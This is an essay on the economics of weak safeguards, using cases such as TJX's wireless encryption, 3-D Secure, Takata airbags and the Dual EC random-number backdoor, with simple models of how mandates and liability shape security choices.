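# Why organisations adopt safety measures known to be weak, and what follows for AI safeguards

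## What does it mean to adopt a safeguard known to be weak?

In November 2005 the chief information officer of TJX, an American discount clothing retailer, suggested that the company could save money by delaying better encryption for its shops' wireless networks, because the payment-card industry's security rules did not yet require it. The shops used an older form of encryption called WEP, and a member of his staff replied that "we are still vulnerable with WEP as our security key". eWeek reported the exchange in 2007, after banks suing TJX over a theft of card data filed the emails in court.

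A safeguard is a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent or limit harm. A weak safeguard has a known flaw that leaves open a substantial part of the harm it is meant to prevent. Organisations knowingly buy and keep such safeguards. The computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* that managers often buy products they know to be "suboptimal or even defective" from big-name suppliers, because doing so makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. He offered this as an observation and did not count cases.

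The pressure can come from a rule that requires some safeguard, the price of a better one, or customers and partners who expect the usual one. TJX faced at least the first two of these pressures.

### The terms

A mandate is a requirement, set by law, contract or purchasing rule, to have a given safeguard. TJX's mandate came by contract. Visa fined Fifth Third Bank, which processed the retailer's card payments, $880,000, and raised the possibility of cutting TJX off from the Visa system; processors typically pass such fines on to the retailer, according to eWeek. (Visa was punishing the seriousness of the breach and the storage of prohibited card data, among other things. The reported breakdown has no separate item for WEP.)

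A standard is a published specification that a safeguard must meet. The standard in this case was the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first published in December 2004. A standard has no force until someone with power over an organisation sets a consequence for ignoring it, as Visa did.

*Conformity assessment*, from the international standards body ISO, describes certification as written assurance by an independent body that "specific requirements" are met. The assurance covers only those requirements, so if a standard permits a weak method, a product or organisation that uses it can still hold a valid certificate.

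A side benefit is what an organisation gains from having a safeguard regardless of how well it works, such as avoided fines, reduced liability or access to customers. For example, some contracts require vendors to be certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and the certificate reassures prospective customers. But Moore (2024) points out in *Security Economics* that certified companies still get hacked, because the requirements are not very demanding.

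A liability shift is a rule that moves the cost of a failure from one party to another, often as a reward for adopting a safeguard. For example, card companies offered a liability shift to online shops that used 3-D Secure, an extra identity check at payment.

The last term is the network effect, in which a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the classic statement of the idea. Anderson uses credit cards as an example. As more merchants accept cards, more customers want them, and as more customers carry cards, more merchants want to accept them, regardless of how secure the cards are.

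### Known to whom, and when

When WEP appeared, which Digital Transactions dates to 1999, no one had published a way to break it, so it was not yet a weak safeguard in the sense above. It had been known to be easy to crack since 2001, according to InternetNews' *PCI Standard Widened for Better Security*. In June 2003 the IEEE, the engineering body that had developed WEP, recommended moving to a successor called WPA. The first card standard came eighteen months later and still did not require WPA. In their *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta relied on the IEEE's advice and the amount of sensitive data TJX held when they judged the risk of a breach foreseeable.

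An organisation has adopted a safeguard known to be weak if the people who chose to buy or keep it knew it was weak when they decided. A published warning shows only that they could have known. Internal messages are better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit, and then they see what the other side's lawyers picked out. TJX, for example, handed over more than 2.5 million pages of documents, according to American Banker.

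People inside TJX also differed in what they knew. The chief information officer believed the company could satisfy the card rules with WEP. Less than three weeks later, while his IT staff were preparing a memo to him, one of them wrote that the company was "truly" not in compliance because it did not rotate its encryption keys. The chief information officer therefore knew, when he proposed saving the money, that the alternative to WEP was better ("clearly best practice", in his words), but he may have been wrong about what the rules allowed.

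The emails do not show that saving money caused the theft. The intruder first got in during July 2005, four months before anyone wrote them, probably through the wireless networks of two shops. TJX began converting from WEP to WPA in October 2005, before the emails, and finished in January 2007. It told the two Canadian privacy commissioners that it had moved earlier than most retailers, and they accepted that few had converted by then. They still found against it, because WEP was only one of several failings. TJX had also kept too much data, monitored its systems too loosely and, as far as they could tell, not moved card data to a separate secure server during the conversion. The intruder was back in the system from May 2006, before the conversion was finished.

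Many organisations adopt weak safeguards without knowing they are weak, and they do so for a different reason. Anderson explained this with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose 100 cars are worth $3,000 each and another 100 are worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Buyers of security products are in much the same position. Better information would fix such a market, but it would have done little for TJX, where the decision-makers already had the information.

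Fraud is different again, because a deceived buyer has not knowingly adopted a weak safeguard, but that changes if the buyer learns the truth and keeps using it. For nearly a decade Iraqi soldiers searched cars at Baghdad checkpoints with a hand-held wand that supposedly pointed at explosives. Dawn's *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (2016) recounts that the wand apparently derived from a $20 gadget for finding golf balls, and British courts had convicted two of the sellers of fraud by 2013. American and British commanders had told the Iraqi government early on that the wands were useless, but it went on using them until a bomb killed almost 300 people in July 2016. Fraud therefore explains the sale but not the use in later years. Corruption probably explains a good deal of that use, since an Iraqi court convicted the head of the interior ministry's bomb squad of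 taking a bribe from the manufacturers. His gain was private, so it is hard to count as a side benefit to the organisation.

Some safeguards are designed to give only partial protection and are described that way. A fire door rated for thirty minutes will fail in a long fire, but the buyer knows this from the rating, and the builder provides alarms and exits to allow for it. The door does not prevent all harm, but it does what it is meant to do, so it is not weak in the sense used here. It would become a weak safeguard if the building's owner relied on it to hold for two hours, knowing that it could not.

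### Weak against what?

Whether a flaw leaves open a "substantial" part of the harm depends on who or what the safeguard is meant to stop. WEP would keep a curious neighbour off a shop's network, but it gave almost no protection against somebody with the right software. An interviewee in SC Magazine's *Worth the upgrade* said that a key could be broken in ten minutes. He also said that the card standard still accepted WEP if the shop changed its keys at least quarterly. A thief who broke a key on the first day of the quarter could then use it for about ninety days.

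(The Canadian commissioners read the standard more strictly and wrote that version 1.1, of September 2006, required WPA. The later record favours the looser reading. In 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council (2008) announced a phase-out of WEP by June 2010, which it would hardly have needed to do had the previous version already ruled WEP out.)

Human opponents also adapt to a safeguard, while natural hazards do not. A safeguard that stops 80% of fires this year should stop about the same share next year. If a safeguard stops 80% of thefts, that share can fall quickly once a thief finds a flaw, exploits it and tells others, even though the safeguard has not changed. An estimate of how much harm a security measure prevents therefore applies to a particular set of attackers at a particular time. A watermark, a pattern hidden in AI output that software with the right key can detect, raises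 the same difficulty because it may catch people who never try to remove it and miss those who do.

A safeguard is known to be weak if it has a flaw that people know about and that leaves much of the harm in place. If any flaw counted, the definition would cover every safeguard, because none is perfect. Anderson argued that in any large, complex system, a part-time attacker will eventually find some bug that a far better staffed defender has missed, because there are so many to find.

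### When an organisation will adopt a safeguard

Economists of security, as Moore explains, usually measure the benefit of a safeguard by the expected loss it prevents, that is, the probability of each loss times its size. An organisation deciding whether to pay will look at something narrower and something extra. It counts only the part of the loss that falls on itself, and it adds the side benefit. It adopts a safeguard when

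*share of the loss it bears × loss avoided + side benefit > cost*

and if two safeguards both pass, it takes the one with the larger surplus.

The organisation's share of the harm is often well below one. When thieves stole the credit records of 143 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, much of the harm fell on those people and on other institutions, Moore notes. After the TJX theft, banks had to sue to try to recover the cost of reissuing cards. Anderson's best evidence that the share matters comes from cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. The comparison covers only four countries, which differ in other ways, but a lack of money cannot explain why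 the banks that spent more on security suffered more fraud.

In an invented example of the rule, a firm's activity causes an expected loss of $1m a year across everyone affected. A weak safeguard costs $0.1m a year and avoids $0.2m of the loss. A strong one costs $0.5m and avoids $0.8m. The table shows the firm's yearly surplus from each, in millions of dollars.

| The firm's situation | Weak safeguard | Strong safeguard | What it buys |
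|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 30% of losses, no side benefit | 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 | 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.26 | Neither |
| Bears 30%, side benefit of 0.30 for having either | 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.26 | 0.24 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.04 | Weak |
| Bears all losses, no side benefit | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | Strong |

In the middle row, the side benefit might be avoiding a yearly fine, which the firm can do by having any safeguard. The fine leads the firm to buy a safeguard but doesn't affect which one it chooses, because avoiding the fine adds the same $0.3m to both columns. After the purchase, $0.8m of expected loss remains, $0.56m of which falls on other people.

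The 30% firm will choose the strong safeguard only if somebody rewards it for the extra strength. The strong safeguard costs $0.4m more than the weak one but saves the firm only $0.18m more (30% of the extra $0.6m in losses avoided), so it must bring side benefits worth at least $0.22m more. If the weak safeguard's side benefits are worth $0.3m, the strong one's must be worth at least $0.52m.

A liability shift can make matters worse. Suppose the 30% firm no longer has to pay its $0.3m share of the losses once it has either safeguard. The weak safeguard then leaves it $0.2m better off than doing nothing, and the strong one leaves it $0.2m worse off. Because the firm no longer pays for the losses, it gains nothing from reducing them further and compares the two safeguards on price alone.

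The three pressures affect the rule in different ways. A mandate creates a side benefit by penalising organisations that lack the safeguard, and the benefit disappears if the mandate does. Market pressure creates one through the free choices of customers and partners, often strengthened by a network effect. Once a customer writes the demand into a contract, it becomes a mandate. Cost can lead a firm to adopt a weak safeguard without anyone else's involvement. In the example, a firm with no side benefit buys the weak safeguard if it bears between half and two thirds of the losses, because the strong one's extra protection would cost it more than it would save. Above two thirds, it buys the strong one.

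The rule also distinguishes firms that know a safeguard is weak from firms that don't. A firm that mistakes the weak safeguard for a strong one enters $0.8m instead of $0.2m, and would change its mind if it learned the truth. The firm in the middle row enters the correct figure and still buys the weak safeguard.

Real firms may reason worse than this. Moore describes a common measure, the return on security investment, which divides the loss avoided by the money spent. The weak safeguard scores 2 and the strong one 1.6, so a firm ranking by that ratio would pick the weak one even if the firm bore the whole loss and would gain three times as much from the strong one.

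Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) sets out a more elaborate model, in which a firm keeps spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. Under two broad sets of assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The strong safeguard above costs 50% of the expected loss, but the firm in that example is offered two fixed products and cannot buy slightly less of the better one.

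Moore warns that models of this kind are conceptual and cannot set a particular company's budget. The probabilities are hard to obtain, and most security chiefs work from published lists of recommended controls without estimating losses at all. The rule is likewise best read as a description of the direction of the incentives. TJX's chief information officer asked his colleagues to agree that the risks were "small or negligible" before cutting the upgrade, which is a rough version of the same calculation. However, eWeek's excerpts from the emails contain no estimate of what a theft would cost or who would pay for it.

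## Why would an organisation choose a safeguard it knows is weak?

When no rule dictates the choice, an organisation usually picks a weak safeguard because it costs less, or because somebody else pays when it fails. In Anderson's 2001 comparison of cash-machine fraud, the British, Norwegian and Dutch banks could leave disputed losses with their customers, who almost never proved a bank wrong. He wrote that these banks became careless and stayed complacent until there were epidemics of fraud.

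Anderson argued that problems are likely when the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. In an example he took from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner may happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect himself, but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using his machine against Amazon.

The comparison doesn't show that the European banks knew their machines were weak. They may not have looked, since a bank that doesn't pay for fraud has little reason to. There is better evidence that Visa knew about flaws in 3-D Secure, the identity check for online card payments. Two researchers published the flaws in 2010, and Visa responded to them but continued to support that version until 2022.

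### How 3-D Secure worked

Visa developed 3-D Secure in 2001, according to EMVCo's *Quick Resource EMV 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022), and sold it as Verified by Visa. MasterCard called its version SecureCode. A card number is not a secret, because every shop where the customer has used the card has seen it, and this is an obvious problem for online payments. Both systems were meant to fix it by adding a password that only the customer and her bank were supposed to know.

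In Murdoch and Anderson, in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*, a 2010 conference paper, a payment runs roughly as follows.

1. The customer types her card number into the shop's checkout page.
2. The shop passes the number to Visa or MasterCard and gets back the web address of a password form.
3. The shop displays the form in a frame inside its own page. (Early versions used a pop-up window, which browsers began to block.)
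4. The customer enters her password, and her bank, or more often a contractor working for the bank, checks it.
5. If the password is right, the shop receives a code, which it submits to its own bank with the payment.

The specification covered the messages between the shop, the card network and the two banks. It let the customer's bank decide how to check the customer's identity, and most of the flaws came from how banks did this.

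### What the banks saved

Customers had to register a password. A bank could have posted one to the customer's home address, which Murdoch and Anderson thought reasonably secure. To save money, the typical bank instead asked customers to choose one the first time they used the card at a participating shop. Some banks first asked for weak evidence of identity, such as a date of birth, and others asked for none. A thief with stolen card details could presumably have chosen the password himself if he reached the registration form before the customer did. Criminals were also copying the form to collect people's banking details.

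Resetting a password was often as easy as setting one. Some banks offered a reset after one or two wrong attempts and asked only for a date of birth, which is easy to find in public records. After two wrong passwords, one bank invited the person typing to choose a new one.

The frame also hid the address bar, so customers could not see who was asking for their passwords, though banks had spent years telling them to check this. When one of the two researchers first saw the form, he traced it to securesuite.co.uk and rang his bank, which told him the site was fraudulent. The site actually belonged to Cyota, the contractor many British banks had hired to run the password check.

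Some of the choices were odd even as ways to save money. One bank asked customers for their cash machine PIN, which trained them to type it into shopping sites. Other banks asked for selected letters of the password, so that software recording the customer's keystrokes would not capture all of it at once. Customers then tended to pick simple passwords and write them down, which broke the bank's terms and gave it grounds to refuse a refund. Murdoch and Anderson suggested that this might make the design rational for the bank, but they offered no evidence that any bank had reasoned that way.

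They also estimated that a bank could give each customer a better safeguard for roughly $20, a small device that displayed the amount and the shop's name and asked her to approve that one payment. Simpler card readers would cost $10 per customer. A bank with ten million customers would therefore have spent $100m more on the better device, and much of the benefit would have gone to others.

Visa disputed part of the criticism. In a statement quoted in American Banker's *Verified by Visa, MasterCard SecureCode Are Weak, Say Researchers*, it called the system a "valuable security layer" and said the researchers had relied partly on theoretical scenarios that ignored Visa's other protections. But it agreed that checks should use more information that changes with each payment, and said some markets had already adopted many of the suggestions. Visa therefore knew that a fixed password was not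 the best available method. Its point about other protections is reasonable, since a bank can still refuse a suspicious payment after the customer has entered the right password. Neither side measured how much fraud the password stopped.

Several people who had built software for 3-D Secure defended it more narrowly in comments on Light Blue Touchpaper (2010), the blog where Anderson summarised the paper. They said the protocol was sound but the banks had made poor choices in implementing it. One reader in Belgium described having to approve payments with a separate card reader and a PIN. If that account is right, banks could do much better under the same standard, and those with cheaper versions had chosen them.

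### Where the losses went

Before 3-D Secure, the shop generally bore the loss when a cardholder denied making an online purchase. If a shop adopted the system, its online payments were treated much like payments made in person, and the customer's bank bore the loss instead. Visa claimed in its marketing that this dealt with 73% of merchant chargebacks, which are disputed payments taken back from the shop. The shop received this side benefit whether the bank's password check was strong or weak.

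The bank could then try to pass the loss on to the customer. By registering a password, she accepted new terms, which she saw in the middle of a purchase and probably didn't read. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms read, "You understand that you are financially responsible for all uses of RBS Secure." Passwords came without the protection that British law gave customers who signed for things. A forged signature was void, and no contract with the bank could make the customer pay for a forged cheque.

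Murdoch and Anderson showed what the terms allowed but did not count how many customers had to pay, which has varied by place and period. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, says that banks refund almost all cases of card fraud. But in a number of other European countries, customers bore more than half of card fraud losses in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

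Murdoch and Anderson also used the shift in liability to explain why 3-D Secure spread while better-engineered systems did not. They compared it with OpenID and InfoCard, which let a website rely on an outside provider to confirm who a user is. A site that did so had no claim against the provider for mistakes, and few organisations would accept that risk. 3-D Secure had a contract that set out who would pay. By 2010 Verified by Visa alone had 250 million users.

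I find this explanation plausible but incomplete.

Sign-on systems could also spread without moving liability. Microsoft's Passport, an earlier system, already had 40 million users when Anderson wrote in 2001, partly because it was bundled with services such as Hotmail. Some of the blog's readers also objected that 3-D Secure was not really a sign-on system, because it connects one card with one bank, whereas OpenID is meant to work across many sites. Many shops refused 3-D Secure where they were free to do so.

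### Lost sales

Only about 3% of American merchants used 3-D Secure in 2013, and about 10% a few years later (Pandy, 2017, *Why 3-Domain Secure should be adopted in the U.S*, Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief). The system was optional and offered merchants relief from fraud losses. Pandy blamed the low adoption on the password step, which confused customers and led more of them to abandon their purchases.

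The lost sales could outweigh the savings on fraud. Suppose a shop sells £1m of goods a year online, makes a profit of 20% on each sale and loses £5,000 a year to fraud. If the password step drives away more than 2.5% of its customers, the shop loses more profit than it could save, even if the step stops every fraud.

This is the best defence of the weaker choices, and it applies to some of the banks' savings as well. Letting a customer choose a password on the spot saved the bank money, but it also let her finish her purchase that day, which she could not have done if she had to wait for a password in the post.

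The evidence on how many sales were lost is poor. Pandy gives no rate. One commenter on Light Blue Touchpaper wrote that a "huge proportion" of customers dropped out, but gave no data. EMVCo, the card networks' standards company, says in *Exploring What's In Store With EMV 3-D Secure* (2022) that its newer system reduces the risk of abandonment, but it was promoting that system. The low take-up among American merchants is stronger evidence because they had money at stake, although the cost of installing the software may also have put them off.

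Mistaken refusals also lose sales. Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, made 64 purchases from two British shops under the newer version of 3-D Secure, using four cards that belonged to one of the experimenters. The cardholder made every purchase, so every refusal was a mistake. They varied the price, the country and the information the browser gave about the computer. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of a refusal at below 5% for a cheap purchase made in Britain from an unaltered computer, and at 50% to 60% for the same purchase made from Germany. The sample is far too small to give a general error rate, but it shows how a check that looks strict can refuse the real cardholder.

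### What replaced it

EMVCo, which six card networks own jointly, published the successor, 3-D Secure 2, in 2016. The shop sends the customer's bank much more information, such as the delivery address and details of the device, and the bank estimates the risk of fraud. If the risk is low, the bank approves the payment without asking the customer anything. Otherwise it asks for further proof, typically a one-time code sent to her phone.

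The bank still bears the loss on a payment it approves this way, whether or not it asked for a code. This is closer to what Anderson recommended, because the bank both decides how hard to check and pays for the fraud, at least until it passes the loss to the customer. Letting some fraud through can therefore be a sensible decision. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the bank asked for further proof in fewer than 5% of cheap purchases made in Britain from an unaltered computer.

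Visa again used liability to get shops to switch to the new version. In *Final Reminder* (2022), Visa announced that it would stop supporting the old version on 15 October 2022, except in six South Asian countries, and that shops which had not switched would bear the fraud losses on payments they could no longer check.

The successor dealt with the fixed password and the practice of inventing one at the checkout. The exchange of messages also seems sound. Watanabe and Yoneyama (2025), in *Formal Verification of Challenge Flow in EMV 3-D Secure and Its Improvement*, translated the part of the specification for requesting further proof of identity into a form that software could check, and found that it met their requirements for secrecy and for resisting impersonation. The check covers only the protocol as written, not whether a shop's software follows it or whether a customer will give her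 code to a thief.

Critics have found problems in those other places. Corella and Lewison (2019), in *Fundamental Security Flaws in the 3-D Secure 2 Cardholder Authentication Specification*, argued that a dishonest merchant's phone app could capture what a customer typed and use it to impersonate her. They had an interest in the result because they were proposing a rival system. Faisal and Dibya (2026), in *The 3DS Oracle*, reported that one deployment they tested revealed information about card accounts before any payment was made, and that some of the companies they told regarded this as intended behaviour.

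Thieves now get round the one-time code mainly by tricking customers into revealing it, according to UK Finance. Its figures for remote purchase fraud, which covers payments online, by phone and by post, have improved in some respects but not others.

| British remote purchase fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Cases | 1.4 million | 3.2 million |
| Average loss per case | £300 | £132 |

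UK Finance credits the codes and related checks with reducing the average loss. Total losses hardly changed, even though people spent more by card. Across all types of card fraud, losses fell by about a third relative to spending over the same period. These figures don't isolate the effect of 3-D Secure 2, because banks also improved their other fraud detection.

European figures show a similar pattern. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong checks on the customer and shops often skip them. Payments abroad are probably riskier for other reasons too, so the missing checks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to the report, criminals are also increasingly manipulating customers into approving fraudulent payments.

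### Takata's cheaper inflators

Cost pressure can weaken a physical safeguard in the same way, as it did with the Japanese company Takata's airbags. An airbag inflates when propellant burns inside a metal canister and fills the bag with gas. Around 2000, Takata began using ammonium nitrate, which was much cheaper than its previous propellant. After years of heat and moisture, ammonium nitrate propellant can break down and burn too fast, bursting the canister and throwing metal fragments at the people in the car.

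Hiroko Tabuchi reported in the New York Times article *A Cheaper Airbag, and Takata's Road to a Deadly Crisis* (2016) that in the late 1990s General Motors asked its existing supplier, Autoliv, to match Takata's price, which was a few dollars lower per airbag. Former Autoliv scientists told her that they had examined Takata's design, judged the propellant too dangerous and refused. Their account is good evidence that a competitor recognised the danger early, but they were recalling events from nearly twenty years before. It also does not show how much of the warning reached the people at General Motors who chose the supplier.

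What the carmakers knew is still disputed. When an inflator ruptured in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. Honda issued its first recall in 2008. Lawyers for car owners later alleged that several carmakers had known of the danger and kept buying the inflators because of the price. The companies denied this. Takata's 2017 guilty plea to wire fraud partly supports them, because Takata admitted giving carmakers false test data for years. Any carmaker that believed the data bought a weak safeguard without knowing it, though Takata knew.

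American regulators have linked at least 28 deaths in the United States to the inflators, about 67 million of which have been recalled there. Takata agreed to pay $1 billion in penalties and compensation and filed for bankruptcy the same year. The company had benefited from its price advantage with each sale, but most of the harm came years later and cost more than it could pay.

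## How do mandates lead organisations to install weak safeguards?

A mandate can give an organisation a reason to install a safeguard it would never choose on merit, because its customers or regulators check whether it has the safeguard but seldom how good it is. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), an algorithm for generating random numbers. Two cryptographers warned in 2007 that it might contain a back door, yet dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it in 2013.

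### What a random number generator does

Encryption needs keys that an attacker cannot guess, so computers need unpredictable numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how software usually gets them. The computer gathers a small amount of physical randomness as a starting value, and an algorithm stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The algorithm adds no randomness of its own, so anyone who knows the starting value can work out every number that follows.

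The generator therefore keeps a secret number, called its state. It uses each state to compute an output and then the next state. Some outputs become secret keys, but others are sent unencrypted over the network, so it must be impossible to work out the state from an output.

Dual EC does this with points on an elliptic curve, a curve on which mathematicians have defined a way to add one point to another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but nobody knows a practical way to look at the result and recover the number. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. If the current state is *s*, then

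*output = the x-coordinate of sQ*

*next state = the x-coordinate of sP*

The design fails if somebody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The attack then takes three steps.

1. The attacker sees one output in the open. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so she tries up to 65,536 possibilities to recover the full point *s*Q.
2. She multiplies that point by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q is the same as *s* × *d*Q, she now has *s*P.
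3. The x-coordinate of *s*P is the next state, from which she can compute all the later numbers, including the keys.

Whoever creates the points P and Q can easily know *d* by making one a multiple of the other and keeping the multiplier. Nobody else can check whether this happened, so the origin of the points mattered, but the standard did not explain it.

### The warnings

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, supplied the algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic standards for US civilian agencies. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially "the public key for some random private key". He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and had told him not to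 discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered.

Other faults became known before NIST published the standard in June 2006. Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that the outputs were measurably biased, and the algorithm was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. NIST still included it as one of four approved generators.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, described the attack in a short conference talk. They showed that a back door was possible but did not claim to know that anyone held *d*. The security writer Bruce Schneier then advised readers of Wired not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers, so it would not withdraw the algorithm.

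This was an odd burden of proof, because anyone who held the secret number had no reason to reveal it. NIST also had an easy remedy. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, it could have generated a new Q by a method that made a hidden multiplier much less likely, and recommended that Q instead.

Dual EC's back door made it weak mainly against attackers who knew *d*. In 2014 a team that included the same three researchers put their own P and Q, with a known *d*, into four software libraries and attacked the encrypted web connections that the libraries set up. On a small research cluster, the attack took under three seconds against one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security, and about an hour against another. Attacking Microsoft's library took between one and three hours, depending on how much traffic the attacker had seen.

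### What certification required

American civilian agencies need cryptographic software that a laboratory has tested against a federal standard called FIPS 140-2. That gives a vendor a large side benefit from the certificate, and the effect reaches beyond the government. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, note that private companies, including some outside the United States, often adopt federal standards that formally bind only the agencies. (They describe Dual EC as a federal standard in its own right. NIST actually published it in a separate set of recommendations, Special Publication 800-90, on which certification relied.)

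Certification did not require Dual EC. DavidJohnston (2014), a commenter on the technology site LWN, pointed out in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* that a product needed any one of the four generators in the NIST publication. He added that no honest implementer used Dual EC, because it was slow and researchers had published attacks on it in 2006. He was right about the rule, so the mandate alone cannot explain why vendors included the worst of the four.

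The rule did force the suspicious points on any vendor that chose Dual EC and wanted a certificate. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points, P and Q, which would have removed the NSA's possible back door. But the standard advised against doing so, and another paragraph barred products with different points from certification, so a vendor that generated its own would lose the government customers that a certificate brought in. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* quotes Kelsey as saying in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used alternative points.

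Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to use their own points. The certification rule is hard to reconcile with that last claim, and according to Bernstein and colleagues, the NSA has never publicly explained the rule.

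### Why two suppliers included it

OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library, shows how certification can lead a project to add a safeguard that no rule requires. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's certification, explained why the project had done so in an OpenSSL bug report in December 2013. A sponsor had asked it to implement the whole NIST publication, including all four generators. Certification was expensive, took about a year on average, and happened only every few years. Dozens of sponsors were paying for features, so the project had an incentive to include as much as possible in each attempt.

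Marquess wrote that the team knew Dual EC had a "dubious reputation", but it was part of an official standard and OpenSSL was meant to be comprehensive. The team asked its test laboratory whether it could choose other points and learned that it could not. The certificate came through on 27 June 2012 (Wheeler 2013, *Case Study*), nearly five years after the public warning.

This case probably caused no harm. OpenSSL left Dual EC off by default, and in 2013 two researchers found a bug that stopped it from working in normal use. Marquess concluded that nobody had ever used it, though Bernstein and colleagues say some users may have quietly fixed the bug. The software had passed the official tests several hundred times with the bug in it.

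In the adoption rule's terms, adding a fourth generator cost little extra, and a sponsor was paying. The side benefit was a single certificate that covered everything on every sponsor's list. Any loss would have fallen on users who switched the generator on. The decision was defensible for a library that also carries other weak algorithms for completeness, but it gave Dual EC one more certified product.

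RSA went much further and made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, so customers who did not choose a generator themselves would have used it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products. It is uncertain what RSA knew at the start. The cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *A few more notes on NSA random number* (2013) discusses a patent application showing that some members of the standards committee on which RSA sat had reason to suspect a back door, but the application does not show that they told RSA. By 2013, however, RSA had kept the default for six years after the conference warning.

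The mandate created a demand for certificates, which explains why a supplier would offer Dual EC, and the official standard made that choice look respectable. Neither explains why a supplier would prefer Dual EC to three faster generators that earned the same certificate. If the Reuters report is right, the supplier that preferred it was paid to do so.

In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC and opened the standard for public comment, then removed the algorithm in April 2014, as Kostyuk and Landau recount. The mathematics had not changed since 2007, but there was now more evidence about who might hold the secret number.

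### When a stricter standard lowers security

Dual EC was a bad item on an approved list. A mandate can also do harm when everything it requires is sound, because an organisation may spend less in response on protection the mandate does not cover. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) models this problem.

A firm has two controls, A and B. The regulator can check A and sets a minimum level for it, but cannot check B. In a later paper by the lead author, *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control* (Lee, 2017), A might be how often outsiders review a firm's firewall rules, which a regulator can count, and B the effort its managers put into security, which a regulator can hardly measure.

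The result depends on how the controls fit together. In the serial case they guard the same route one behind the other, and an attacker must defeat both. In the parallel case they guard separate routes, like firewalls at two entrances to a company's network, and an attacker needs to defeat only one. If *a* and *b* are the shares of attacks that each control stops, the firm's security is

*serial: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

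*parallel: a × b*

The firm improves B until a little more improvement would cost as much as it saves. In the serial case, B matters only for attacks that get past A. A stricter standard for A leaves fewer of those, so the firm spends less on B. This is a sensible saving, and if nothing else changes, the firm is often safer overall.

In the model, liability relief excuses a compliant firm from part of its loss after a breach, and that part grows with *a*, the level of A. If the relief rate is *k*, the firm bears only a fraction (1 − *ka*) of the loss. A stricter standard then weakens the case for B in two ways, because fewer attacks reach B and the firm bears less of the loss from each one that succeeds.

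For example, suppose a breach costs the firm $10 million before any relief, and A is expensive enough that the firm does exactly what the standard demands. B's marginal cost, in millions of dollars, is *b*/(1 − *b*), which rises steeply as B approaches perfection. Under the equations in the paper's *Electronic Companion*, the firm's best choice is then *b* = *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the amount, in millions of dollars, that a perfect B would save the firm.

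With a standard of 50% and a relief rate of 0.8, compliance excuses the firm from 40% of the loss, which leaves $6 million. Half of the attacks get past A, so a perfect B would save $3 million, and the firm sets B at 3/4, or 75%. An attack succeeds if it gets past both controls, which happens 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time. The table gives the results for other standards.

| Standard for A | B without relief | Attacks that succeed | B with relief | Attacks that succeed |
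|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 8.9% | 87% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 83% | 8.3% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 67% | 6.7% | 42% | 11.6% |

Without relief, each tightening of the standard makes the firm safer, though by much less than the improvement in A would suggest. With relief, raising the standard from 20% to 50% makes the firm less safe. At 80%, it is still less safe than at 20% because it has let B fall by half, even though a regulator who looked only at A would see a fourfold improvement.

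These numbers come from one invented cost curve. The paper proves that security can fall with other curves even without relief, if the firm has enough to lose from a breach.

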